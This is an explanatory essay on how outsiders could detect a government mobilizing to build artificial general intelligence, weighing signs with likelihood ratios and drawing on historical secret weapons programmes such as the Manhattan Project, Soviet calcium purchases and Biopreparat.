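# Signs that a government is mobilizing to build artificial general intelligence

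## What a state AGI effort would be, and how a sign of one is weighed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, defines it as AI that is at human level or better in every cognitive area. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes it as technology that can automate complex knowledge work by doing it at least as well as people can. Others focus on superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than humans, which they expect soon after AGI. Private companies do most of the work towards AGI today. The few that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

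A state AGI effort is a programme in which a government sets the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and directs people, money and computing capacity to it, in its own facilities or through companies. The government could take over existing work on AGI, steer it or duplicate it. Mobilization means the steps the government takes to gather those resources. Outsiders might not hear of such a programme for some time, either because officials kept it secret or because it grew out of smaller arrangements that nobody thought to announce. They would have to infer it from what officials must do to run it. Officials must find money, vet staff, limit what researchers may publish and secure computing capacity, and each of these acts involves someone outside the programme.

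### Three forms the effort could take

The lightest form leaves the companies in place and works through contracts. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares it to the US Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government pays the company to build what the contract specifies. An accompanying access agreement lets officials use a model before the public can, or instead of the public. It might also give them the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone can use to run it. Researchers remain company employees and may keep working in the same offices. The company also keeps selling other products, much as Boeing built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

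In a directed consortium, the government brings rival companies into one programme. Aschenbrenner thinks a joint venture of cloud providers, AI developers and the government is a likely form, with the developers agreeing to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). The companies would pool their chips, staff and trade secrets, and the government need not own any of it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a US president might be able to use emergency powers over industry to reserve the necessary computing resources for one project. That would stop frontier training elsewhere without nationalizing any company, though the reach of those powers is disputed.

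A government-run laboratory would involve the most state control. The state employs the researchers, controls the machines and decides who may use the result. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a single project under direct US control as the extreme end of a range, and reports that experts disagree about how likely it is. In practice the forms would overlap. Aschenbrenner thinks literal nationalization is unnecessary, but he expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, which is a feature of the government laboratory. An effort could also start as a set of contracts and later come under direct government control.

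Regulation falls outside the definition because it puts conditions on work that companies have chosen for themselves. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, required developers to notify the government of plans to train models above a set amount of computation and to disclose their safety test results. Companies still decided what to train, and no AGI programme stopped when President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ordinary purchases also fall outside the definition. An agency that buys chatbot licences, or even a version of a model for secret networks, is buying a product that the company would have built anyway.

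A rough way to separate these cases is to ask what would happen to the plan for reaching AGI if the government withdrew. If the goal itself, or the money and machines behind it, would disappear, then it was a state effort. A company that was only regulated would carry on, possibly faster, and one that only sold to the government would lose a customer. The test gets harder to apply as purchases grow, because a customer large enough to pay for a data centre has some say in what the data centre is for. At that point there is no clean line between a purchase and a state effort.

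### Why some expect such an effort and others do not

Aschenbrenner forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and by late 2026 at the earliest. In his scenario, AI systems improve until they automate software engineering and other office work, and scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. Then something frightens Washington: a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese intelligence has penetrated the leading developers. He argues that the government would then act late and clumsily but on an enormous scale, as it did in March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of treating Covid as a distant worry.

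He insists that he is describing what will happen, whatever anyone would prefer. He argues that no start-up can keep its model weights safe from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that only a state can protect data centres from attack and enforce limits on other countries. He also expects that a democracy will not leave what he regards as a decisive weapon under a chief executive's sole command, and that the fastest phase of progress will demand decisions more like those of a war than those of a regulator. These are decent reasons to expect deep government involvement but weaker reasons to expect a state AGI effort, since a government could supply guards, counter-intelligence and export rules while companies kept control of the goal and the budget. He also supports his claim of inevitability by saying that friends in San Francisco mostly found the idea obvious once they considered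 it, which is thin evidence.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, similarly expect that if a national project comes, officials will suddenly see the need for it. They interviewed over 100 specialists, from laboratory researchers to former intelligence officers. They leave open whether the state should nationalize the developers or contract with them. A former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". If he was right about early 2025, his remark is evidence against a well-developed hidden effort at that time, although a researcher at one company could not have ruled one out.

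The main reason to think a state effort is unlikely is that Aschenbrenner's premises also fit technologies that never led to one. Electricity, steel, computing and the internet all grew quickly, transformed every economy and became indispensable to armies. Governments remained customers, often not the largest ones, and kept their secrets in the last few steps of production, where a common industrial input becomes a particular bomber or submarine. Nuclear weapons are the exception because they have no use except as weapons. On this view, a large AI model is like electricity because it needs tools, data and military context before it has a military use, and the state already knows how to guard those.

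The reply is that AI has a choke point which electricity lacked. Training a leading model takes a concentration of chips that few organisations can afford, and the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. So the disagreement depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military advantage. If it takes a great deal, the state can leave the industry open and guard the final steps. Aschenbrenner's prediction is much more plausible if an army could use a stolen model almost immediately. Another possibility, unwelcome to both sides, is that officials become alarmed only after capable models have spread too widely to recall. Kannegieter separately questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's dates.

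Other critics argue instead that the effort would be unwise. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) respond to a US congressional commission that recommended such a programme in November 2024. They object that a secret, centralized military project would concentrate power and destroy public trust. They compare it to nuclear power, which lost public confidence even though, by their count, it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. They also warn that the project would invite a race to build power plants and data centres, an area where China is strong. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology that most benefits the country that applies it most widely. They would model a national programme on Apollo, the public, civilian Moon programme.

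An argument that a project is unwise makes the project less likely only to the extent that it persuades decision-makers. An Apollo-style programme would still be a state AGI effort if its goal were AGI, but it would be announced, so nobody would need to detect it.

### Early signs and late ones

A leading indicator is a sign that appears before the government announces the effort or has it fully running. A simultaneous sign appears while the effort is running, such as the electricity its data centre uses. A late sign appears afterwards, in audits, court files and memoirs. People who worked with such signs professionally came to distrust this scheme.

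From about 1948, American intelligence agencies watched for surprise attack by compiling indicator lists, which set out the steps an adversary would probably take before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo recalls in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook she first wrote for analysts in the early 1970s, that the lists once sorted these steps into long-range, intermediate and short-range. The agencies dropped the sorting because events repeatedly failed to fit it. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilized and moved to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly drew its ammunition on 9 May and then handed it back. Before the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956, all the preparations took place within a few days.

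Some preparations begin so long before an event that they are almost no help in predicting it. Grabo's example is the start of a large submarine programme. A new chip factory or power station is a similarly weak sign of a state AGI effort, because it would serve such an effort only several years later and would also serve every other user of chips and power.

Information also arrives late. Grabo told analysts to file each item under the date of the event, not the date the report arrived, so they could see which events belonged together. Every sign of a state AGI effort has these two dates. A legislature might openly vote money a year before work begins, which would give outsiders early warning. An order forbidding publication might take effect the day work begins, but it would give no early warning if outsiders didn't learn of it for a decade.

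Grabo had modest hopes for the lists. Even a major mobilization involves only a fraction of the steps on a thorough list, and the best collection system detects even fewer. She wrote that ticking off items had never produced warning and never would. Professionals also disagree about which single sign would be conclusive. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, which the US Army War College published, describes a meeting at which military planners each named what they considered an unmistakable sign of coming war. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began.

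### How much a sign is worth

Evidence is diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. Richards Heuer (1999) illustrates this with a fever in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). A doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause fever. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer has analysts take one item of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each explanation. People find this unnatural because they usually pick a favourite explanation and collect whatever agrees with it, and most of that evidence also fits the rival explanations.

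The likelihood ratio puts a number on this quality. It is the probability of seeing the sign if a state AGI effort exists, divided by the probability of seeing the same sign if none exists. A ratio of 1 means that the sign is worthless as evidence, however dramatic it looks. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes trials at the CIA in which analysts judged only this ratio and left a machine to add up the results. His example is a foreign army moving troops to a border. An analyst who thinks the move twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not enters a ratio of 2. The machine then applies Bayes' rule in its odds form:

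revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Zlotnick made no large claims for the procedure, but he thought the trials justified running more.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a state AGI effort exists, then sees a sudden round of government vetting at a frontier developer. Suppose this sign would appear 80% of the time if an effort existed and 20% of the time if none did. The ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The rest of the table uses the same calculation.

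| What the observer learns (all figures invented) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a state effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 10% |
| The sign appears | 4 | about 31% |
| The sign appears, and so does an independent second sign with ratio 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | about 57% |
| The sign appears, and so does a second sign that largely repeats it, with ratio 1.2 | 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 | about 35% |
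| The sign fails to appear | 20/80 = 0.25 | about 3% |
| The sign fails to appear, but the state would hide it in most cases | 70/80 = 0.875 | about 9% |

Even after a good sign, this observer thinks that an effort probably does not exist, because the prior was low. The prior is a judgement, and reasonable people differ about it. On the same evidence, someone who began at 2% would reach only about 8%, while someone who began at 30% would reach about 63%. Any prior is rough, because a state AGI effort has few close precedents, but an analyst who doesn't state one still relies on one. The US National Academies record an objection that Heuer's method gives no weight to how plausible each explanation was before the evidence came in.

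The gap between 57% and 35% comes from the overlap between the signs. Suppose the public learns of vetting at a company, and a week later learns of a new rule there against discussing work outside the building. If both came from one security review, the rule adds little once the vetting is known. Newspapers that repeat one leaked memo add even less. Signs from separate fields, such as a budget, a hiring pattern and an electricity contract, are more likely to be independent, because one decision by one company is less likely to have caused them all. Grabo gives another reason to look widely, which is that larger and riskier ventures disturb more fields of activity.

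An official denial loses value as evidence over time, because governments change their minds. Zlotnick cites the Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was defensive, which no sensible analyst could have read as a permanent promise. He also distinguishes evidence that reflects a policy from evidence that might cause one. President Kennedy warned Moscow several times that year against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst reasoning mechanically would count these warnings as a sign of missiles, because a president is more likely to give them when missiles are on their way, but Kennedy meant them to keep the missiles out.

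Public calls for a state AGI project pose a similar problem. If Aschenbrenner's essay matters, it is because officials may read it and act, not because a hidden programme produced it. For such cases, Zlotnick advises skipping the likelihood ratio, imagining even odds before the event, and estimating directly what the odds would be after it.

### What silence is worth

The last two rows of the table cover the absence of a sign. If the sign appears in 80% of worlds with an effort and 20% of worlds without one, it is absent in 20% and 80% of them respectively. Its absence therefore has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers a 10% probability to about 3%. If the state conceals the sign so well that it appears in only 30% of worlds with an effort, its absence is nearly as common with an effort as without one, and lowers 10% only to about 9%. Concealment also makes seeing the sign weaker evidence of an effort.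 The ratio is then 30% to 20%, or 1.5, which raises 10% to only about 14%.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives a short routine for handling missing evidence. The analyst lists what should be visible if the explanation were true, then asks whether each missing item is absent because it has not happened, outsiders could never observe it, someone is concealing it, or nobody has looked. Heuer cautions that a well-run deception leaves little evidence, so finding none in the files does not rule deception out.

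Historical cases justify some humility about whether analysts would notice a state AGI effort. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of combat troops to Cuba with tanks, aircraft equipment and missile regiments. Grabo reports that not even a rumour of the movement inside the Soviet Union reached the West, and American analysts noticed only the part that went by sea. In August 1961 East Germany closed the sector border in Berlin almost in view of Western patrols, where Western intelligence believed its coverage was best. Grabo also notes that a daily report of "situation normal" will be right about 95% of the time even if no information comes in. Someone who has reported each year that no state AGI effort exists may likewise have a good record without being able to detect one.

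In online discussion of Aschenbrenner's essay, one participant argued that no secret AGI project had begun because the top researchers had not visibly left public life. Their continued presence is some evidence against a government laboratory on a closed site, since colleagues would notice if well-known people disappeared from conferences, social media and the job market. But an effort run through government contracts might not cause such disappearances. A researcher whose employer holds a contract can keep the same job and public profile, and may not even know which goal the work serves.

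The invented example can be extended by dividing the observer's 10% into 2 percentage points for a government laboratory, 3 for a consortium and 5 for companies under contract. The assumed chance that leading researchers remain in public view is 20% with a laboratory, 60% with a consortium, 95% with contracts and 98% with no effort. Seeing them still in view lowers the total from 10% to about 7%. The probability of a laboratory falls from 2% to less than 0.5%, while that of contracts stays at 5%. Their visibility is therefore fairly strong evidence against a hidden laboratory but hardly any against contracts, which would be the easiest arrangement to set up. On the same figures, a visible disappearance of leading researchers would raise the total to about 63%.

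The same participant thought congressional hearings were evidence for the same conclusion, because members seemed to be encountering the subject for the first time. This evidence is weaker still, since most of Congress would know nothing about a closely held programme, just as most members knew nothing about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

### The commercial explanation

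For every sign of a state AGI effort, another possible explanation is that a company did the same thing to make money. Frontier developers keep their methods secret from competitors. Aschenbrenner notes that by 2024 they were no longer publishing key algorithms of the kind they had published a couple of years earlier. They also have reason to vet staff and restrict access, since rivals and foreign intelligence services want what they have. Some of this secrecy even excludes the government. The former researcher whom Harris and Harris interviewed said that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials. An outsider who saw only the crackdown might mistake it for a state programme's security measures.

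Construction can be misleading in the same way. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4% of US output a year, by Chessen and Martell's estimate, which would be around $100 billion today. Spending on that scale for a single technical goal used to imply that a government was behind it. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, puts the yearly investment committed to Stargate, the data-centre venture of OpenAI and its partners, at roughly the same amount, and describes the venture as a step towards a new Manhattan Project. Stargate might become one, but companies that expected large profits from AI would build it too, so its size is only weak evidence of a government effort.

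Commercial activity raises the bottom number of the ratio in the worked example. If companies would produce a sign in 60% of worlds with no state effort, rather than 20%, the ratio drops from 4 to about 1.3, and seeing the sign raises the observer's estimate of the chance of a state effort from 10% to only about 13%.

Zlotnick explains why this gets worse as evidence accumulates. An explanation such as "nothing unusual is happening" often combines two explanations. In his example, a large country threatens a small neighbour. "No invasion" might mean that the large country will leave its neighbour alone, or that it will apply every pressure short of invasion. Weeks of threats and military alerts rule out the peaceful version, but the pressure version remains possible. Troop movements are almost as likely under that version as under an invasion, so when troops march to the border, the odds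 of invasion barely change.

"No state AGI effort" can also mean two things. Companies could be publishing freely and building modestly, or they could be in an expensive, secretive race. Secrecy and vast construction have already ruled out the first case. Further secrecy fits a commercial race about as well as it fits a state programme, so many examples of it are not much stronger evidence of a state programme than a few.

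Grabo tells analysts to keep an odd fact on file until they have a really satisfactory "other explanation" for it, and not to accept an explanation just because it is the most reassuring one. For AGI, that means asking what a company gains from the particular act. A company has an obvious business reason to guard a training method. Its reason is less obvious when it turns away paying customers to reserve chips for an unnamed user, or sends senior researchers to a site with no product attached, so the likelihood ratio for those acts is higher.

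A sign carries more weight still if it is an act that only a government can perform, such as classifying information, granting a security clearance, appropriating public money or legally obliging a supplier to fill its order first. Governments also do all of these things for ordinary defence work, so even these acts need closer examination. A clearance for a company engineer, for example, may mean only that the company sells software to the army. The useful evidence is whose work the act covers, how much computing capacity it commits, and whether its goal is a better product for an agency or AGI itself.

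## What outsiders could see of earlier secret programmes

Outsiders cannot yet check the signs of a state AGI effort against a confirmed example. Earlier secret weapons programmes are the nearest substitute, because archives and memoirs now let historians compare what outsiders noticed with what officials were doing. Nuclear weapons programmes are the best documented of these.

### The American bomb

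During 1940, physicists in the United States stopped publishing their work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb, although no government had ordered them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré who feared a German bomb, had been urging colleagues not to publish since early 1939, and in 1940 American scientists set up a voluntary system for withholding sensitive papers. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of atomic papers from scientific journals to the end of that year. The army did not say that it wished to relax the wartime restrictions until 1946 (APS News, 2024).

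The best-known outsider to infer a secret programme from missing publications was Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. He found no new papers on nuclear physics in the American journals and concluded that there was a secret project, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet project's later scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, recalled that the "complete lack of any American response" to Flyorov's discovery had helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were working in secret. Golovin's remark comes third-hand, through the American weapons scientist Herbert York and the bookseller Ptak, and people tend to remember clues as clearer than they were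 once they know the outcome.

The letter probably mattered less than legend has it. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a scholarly review of the same history, credits the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the British and American plans, in early 1942. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, attributes the small programme that followed to both the scientists' prodding and the spies' reports. The order of 28 September 1942, as quoted by Kovalchuk and colleagues, called only for feasibility research and a report on a possible uranium bomb by April 1943. In 1944 the resulting laboratory had 100 people, including support staff, and Kurchatov was pleading with Beria for more help.

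Flyorov was right, but the silence was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. It began before President Roosevelt approved a serious effort to build a bomb in October 1941, which the army took over the following year. Someone who noticed the missing papers in late 1940 could fairly have concluded only that American physicists thought a bomb might be possible. By 1942 the silence was better evidence, partly because physicists had no commercial reason to hide results. Even then, it persuaded mainly people who already believed that a bomb could work. German physicists could have noticed the same gap, yet when their British captors told a group of them about Hiroshima in August 1945, several at first refused to believe it.

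American security officers had the reverse problem, a published story that looked like a leak but was not. The March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* included "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily. According to the website Flying Cars and Food Pills, Cartmill had suggested a story about a "super-bomb" to his editor, John W. Campbell, who replied on 16 August 1943. Campbell supplied much of the physics from open publications. Counter-intelligence agents questioned both men and found no leak.

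The rest of the account is anecdotal. Campbell liked to tell how he persuaded the investigators to let him keep printing atomic stories by arguing that their sudden absence would alert the enemy. In another anecdote, he guessed that something was happening in New Mexico when many of his subscribers moved to the same post office box in Santa Fe. Both anecdotes come from Campbell and flatter him. The argument in the first is sound whether or not he made it, since Flyorov had reasoned from just such an absence. The investigation also revealed more than "Deadline" itself, which showed only that a bomb was conceivable. Anyone who heard that federal agents had visited its author learned that the government was worried about uranium.

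Most members of Congress funded the Manhattan Project without knowing it existed. The War Department hid the cost, about $2 billion, under broad army headings such as "Expediting Production" and "Engineer Service, Army", which already covered so much wartime construction that a reader of the budget would have noticed nothing. By 1944 the sums were too large to pass without help from congressional leaders, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues briefed seven of the 531 members, three House leaders in February and four senators in June.

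Senator Harry Truman came close to finding it anyway. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in war contracts, and in June 1943 he asked about a huge project near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building reactors to make plutonium. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him by telephone that only two or three people in the world, Stimson included, knew what it was for. The committee had found a real sign, an enormously expensive site with no stated product, and had the legal power to demand an explanation, but Truman chose to trust Stimson and dropped the matter. He tried again in 1944, was refused again, and learned about the bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

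Suppliers to the Manhattan Project saw its priority ratings, which determined how soon wartime manufacturers filled government orders. The project's first rating, AA-3, was too low to secure scarce materials that were also needed for ships and aircraft. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, its new commander, obtained authority from the War Production Board to use AAA, the highest rating, where he needed it. A supplier who received an AAA order knew that it was urgent but not why, and urgent orders were common in 1942. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 National Academies report, says that Soviet intelligence learned the outlines of the project, and many technical details, from people connected with it.

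### Calcium for the Soviet bomb

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, came forward in Berlin to report that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, and that trucks were taking it away in boxes addressed to Zaporozhe in Ukraine. He thought that calcium slowed something down in the making of atomic explosives. He was wrong about the chemistry, but the American analysts who read his report knew that Germany's wartime uranium firm had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal. They also knew that the firm's research chief, Nikolaus Riehl, was now working for the Soviet Union with his whole team. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of those analysts, recalls the episode in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

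The analysts next asked who else might want so much calcium, which was probably their best decision. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95% pure calcium for radio tubes, and non-atomic users in the United States took 3 to 5 tons a year. The Soviet order was for 30 tons a month, at a purity that required the plant to distil it. Frank Spedding, a uranium specialist in Iowa, explained that purity mattered because traces of elements such as boron, carried from the calcium into the uranium, absorb neutrons and stop a reactor. British colleagues also surveyed ordinary uses of calcium to make sure that the order was not misleading. The chance of seeing such an order without an atomic programme was close to zero.

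Finding where the calcium went took longer, because reports named half a dozen towns. The evidence eventually pointed to Elektrostal, about 40 miles east of Moscow. A German physicist who had been there for a job interview said that Riehl was producing uranium on an industrial scale, and Riehl's former secretary had a letter from him postmarked Elektrostal. An older British report described three carloads of uranium ore going to the same town. Then a source with access to the Bitterfeld records provided papers for three rail cars of calcium that left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. By 1948 a British agent at the plant was supplying shipment figures box by box.

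The analysts could estimate how much uranium metal the Soviet Union could make from its supply of distilled calcium. In the furnace, two atoms of calcium remove the fluorine from one molecule of uranium tetrafluoride, leaving uranium metal. A ton of calcium can produce at most nearly 3 tons of uranium this way, and real furnaces produce less. In mid-1949 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 680 tons of distilled calcium, which they thought was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium, or about 2.2 tons per ton of calcium. Their separate estimate based on Soviet uranium ore was lower, with 850 tons of uranium probable and 1,320 possible.

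They trusted the ore estimate. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the dates that resulted.

| Date of the American report | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
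| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. The analysts' forecasts had become less accurate as the evidence improved. The test came less than a year before the earliest date they thought possible, but almost four years before the date they thought most likely.

The June 1947 report is an example of this mistake. Its drafters recognized that the calcium implied two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, but concluded that the programme must be going badly because the Soviet Union lacked the ore to fuel them. The ore figures came from pre-war geological surveys, and Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. In effect, the analysts gave old, indirect evidence more weight than recent shipping records. They also based their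 timetable on the American project, without accounting for what Soviet scientists had gained from spies, German specialists and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

Lowenhaupt blames hubris. Steury adds that most of the analysts were scientists who may have been uneasy with agents' reports, and that the office had other concerns. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

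The calcium was excellent evidence that a programme existed and fair evidence of its size, but it left the timing uncertain, because that had to be inferred from details that were easy to misread. In November 1946 the Soviet buyers sent Bitterfeld purity limits that they had worked out from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts guessed from the change that Soviet scientists had been experimenting with a partial model of a reactor. In fact the first Soviet research reactor had started up on Christmas Day 1946, and the analysts' guesses were running six months late. Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for about a year from mid-1948. The analysts took this as a sign of progress, inferring that the Soviet Union had opened a distillation plant of its own, and Lowenhaupt still thinks they were right.

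The Soviet test itself was easier to detect because the United States had prepared for it. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that in April 1947 Lewis Strauss, of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover a foreign test. The United States then put radiation detectors on weather planes that flew along the Soviet Union's eastern coast, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. President Truman announced the explosion promptly, on 23 September 1949, but the test was a late sign of the programme because the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

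### Programmes that outsiders missed

Outsiders had much less evidence of Soviet biological weapons work. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organization for drugs and vaccines. Its institutes made real medical products and also studied how to use diseases such as plague and smallpox as weapons. Outsiders could see laboratories, fermenters and many thousands of employees, all of which a large pharmaceutical industry also needs.

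The one prominent warning came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The spores had escaped from a military plant that was not part of Biopreparat, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments got a clear picture of Biopreparat, the civilian side of the programme, only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then it had been running for about 15 years.

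Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the programme had nearly succeeded when Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The inspection agreement gave inspectors little authority to look beyond the sites Iraq had declared. Its negotiators had assumed, among other things, that national intelligence agencies would find any secret facilities and report them. Analysts may also have been looking for other equipment, because Iraq's main effort enriched uranium by an electromagnetic method from the 1940s that most specialists considered obsolete.

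The agency's wider record shows the same difference between declared and undeclared sites. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these inspections. But under the same agreements, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and suspicious purchases by South Korea. In North Korea, however, the first inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

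After Iraq, many states accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. Baker found no known major failure under this stronger system, but he considers it nearly untested against secret weapons work, and notes that inspectors still depend on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. The checks are also slow. For 2021, the agency had still not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

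The failure to foresee India's nuclear tests of May 1998 was of a different kind, because everyone knew that the programme existed. In late 1995 American satellites had photographed preparations at the Pokhran test site. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, which dissuaded India from testing but also showed its engineers what the satellites could see. In 1998 they did much of the work at night and told very few people. The United States learned of the first three explosions, on 11 May, from the Indian prime minister's announcement. His party had taken office in March after promising in its election manifesto to bring nuclear weapons into service. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, partly blamed analysts' assumption that Indian leaders would weigh the consequences as Americans would.

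### False alarms

The American bomb project began with a misjudgement of the German one. Szilard and other émigrés believed they were racing Hitler, because German scientists had discovered fission and the German army had started a uranium programme in 1939. They were right that Germany was interested, but they wrongly inferred a crash programme. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, partly because it would take too long to affect the war.

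Some false signs come from the state itself. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 American analysts could find only four of the missiles.

The most damaging false alarm, like the calcium case, involved a purchase. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes, and the United States had a shipment seized in Jordan. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. The US intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 adopted that view and used it as a main piece of evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, because the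 tubes would have made poor centrifuges and matched the dimensions of an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq was already producing. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no revived centrifuge programme and concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

In both cases analysts had physical samples, exact specifications and a buyer they already suspected. The calcium team looked hard for an innocent use and could not find one. The tubes matched a known innocent use, in rockets, to the millimetre, but the majority dismissed it by arguing that the specifications were stricter than a rocket needed. Suspicion was reasonable in 2001, since Iraq had hidden a programme before. That history should have raised the prior probability of another programme, but it did not make the tubes themselves better evidence of one.

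### Which signs gave warning

The calcium was informative because it was essential and had almost no other large user. The National Academies apply similar reasoning to finished plants. A reactor that makes plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and satellites can detect it. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for the same number of bombs needs about 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, like many large commercial buildings. So a state can choose a method that is harder to see, and an observer who watches only for reactors will miss a centrifuge plant.

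Insiders gave the clearest warnings about what a programme was for. Pasechnik could say what the fermenters were meant to do, which no photograph could have shown. A larger programme has more people who might talk, but a few hundred loyal employees can evidently keep a secret for years. By the National Academies' figures, South Africa's secret weapons programme employed about 1,000 people over its life, never more than 300 at a time, and built six bombs before the government disclosed it.

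Budgets and priority ratings have the worst record as warnings, at least in wartime. The American programme had a large budget and high priority ratings, but the people who saw them either lacked the context to interpret them or, like Truman, agreed to stop asking. These signs might be more informative in peacetime, when there are fewer other explanations for a sudden claim on money or factories.

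Many signs, such as the missing papers in 1940 and German uranium research in 1939, showed that capable people took a weapon seriously, but not that anyone had decided to build one. Large orders to a strict specification are better evidence of a decision, because somebody has begun to pay for it. Hardly any signs revealed a programme's timing. The calcium analysts were wrong by years, and outsiders did not detect India's preparations until the test explosion.

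This evidence comes from a biased sample. Historians can study only the programmes that came to light, which happened because the state tested a weapon, lost a war, suffered a defection or chose to confess. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders detected 8 of 10 known programmes in time. If 5 more stayed hidden for good, the true rate is 8 of 15, or 53% rather than 80%. Similarly, Flyorov's inference is famous because it was correct, while nobody has kept a record of scientists who wrongly suspected a secret programme because a journal published fewer papers. Agencies also have reasons to keep their successful detections secret, which makes detection look less common than it was.

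Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. States that want a weapon for deterrence or prestige benefit from letting others know they have it, and old secrets often come out when leaders or incentives change. He notes Israel and South Africa as exceptions because they were slow to announce their weapons. The first reason applies poorly to AGI. A state that used AGI to break into foreign networks or speed up weapons research might gain more by hiding it, and it would not need a test that scatters debris into the atmosphere.

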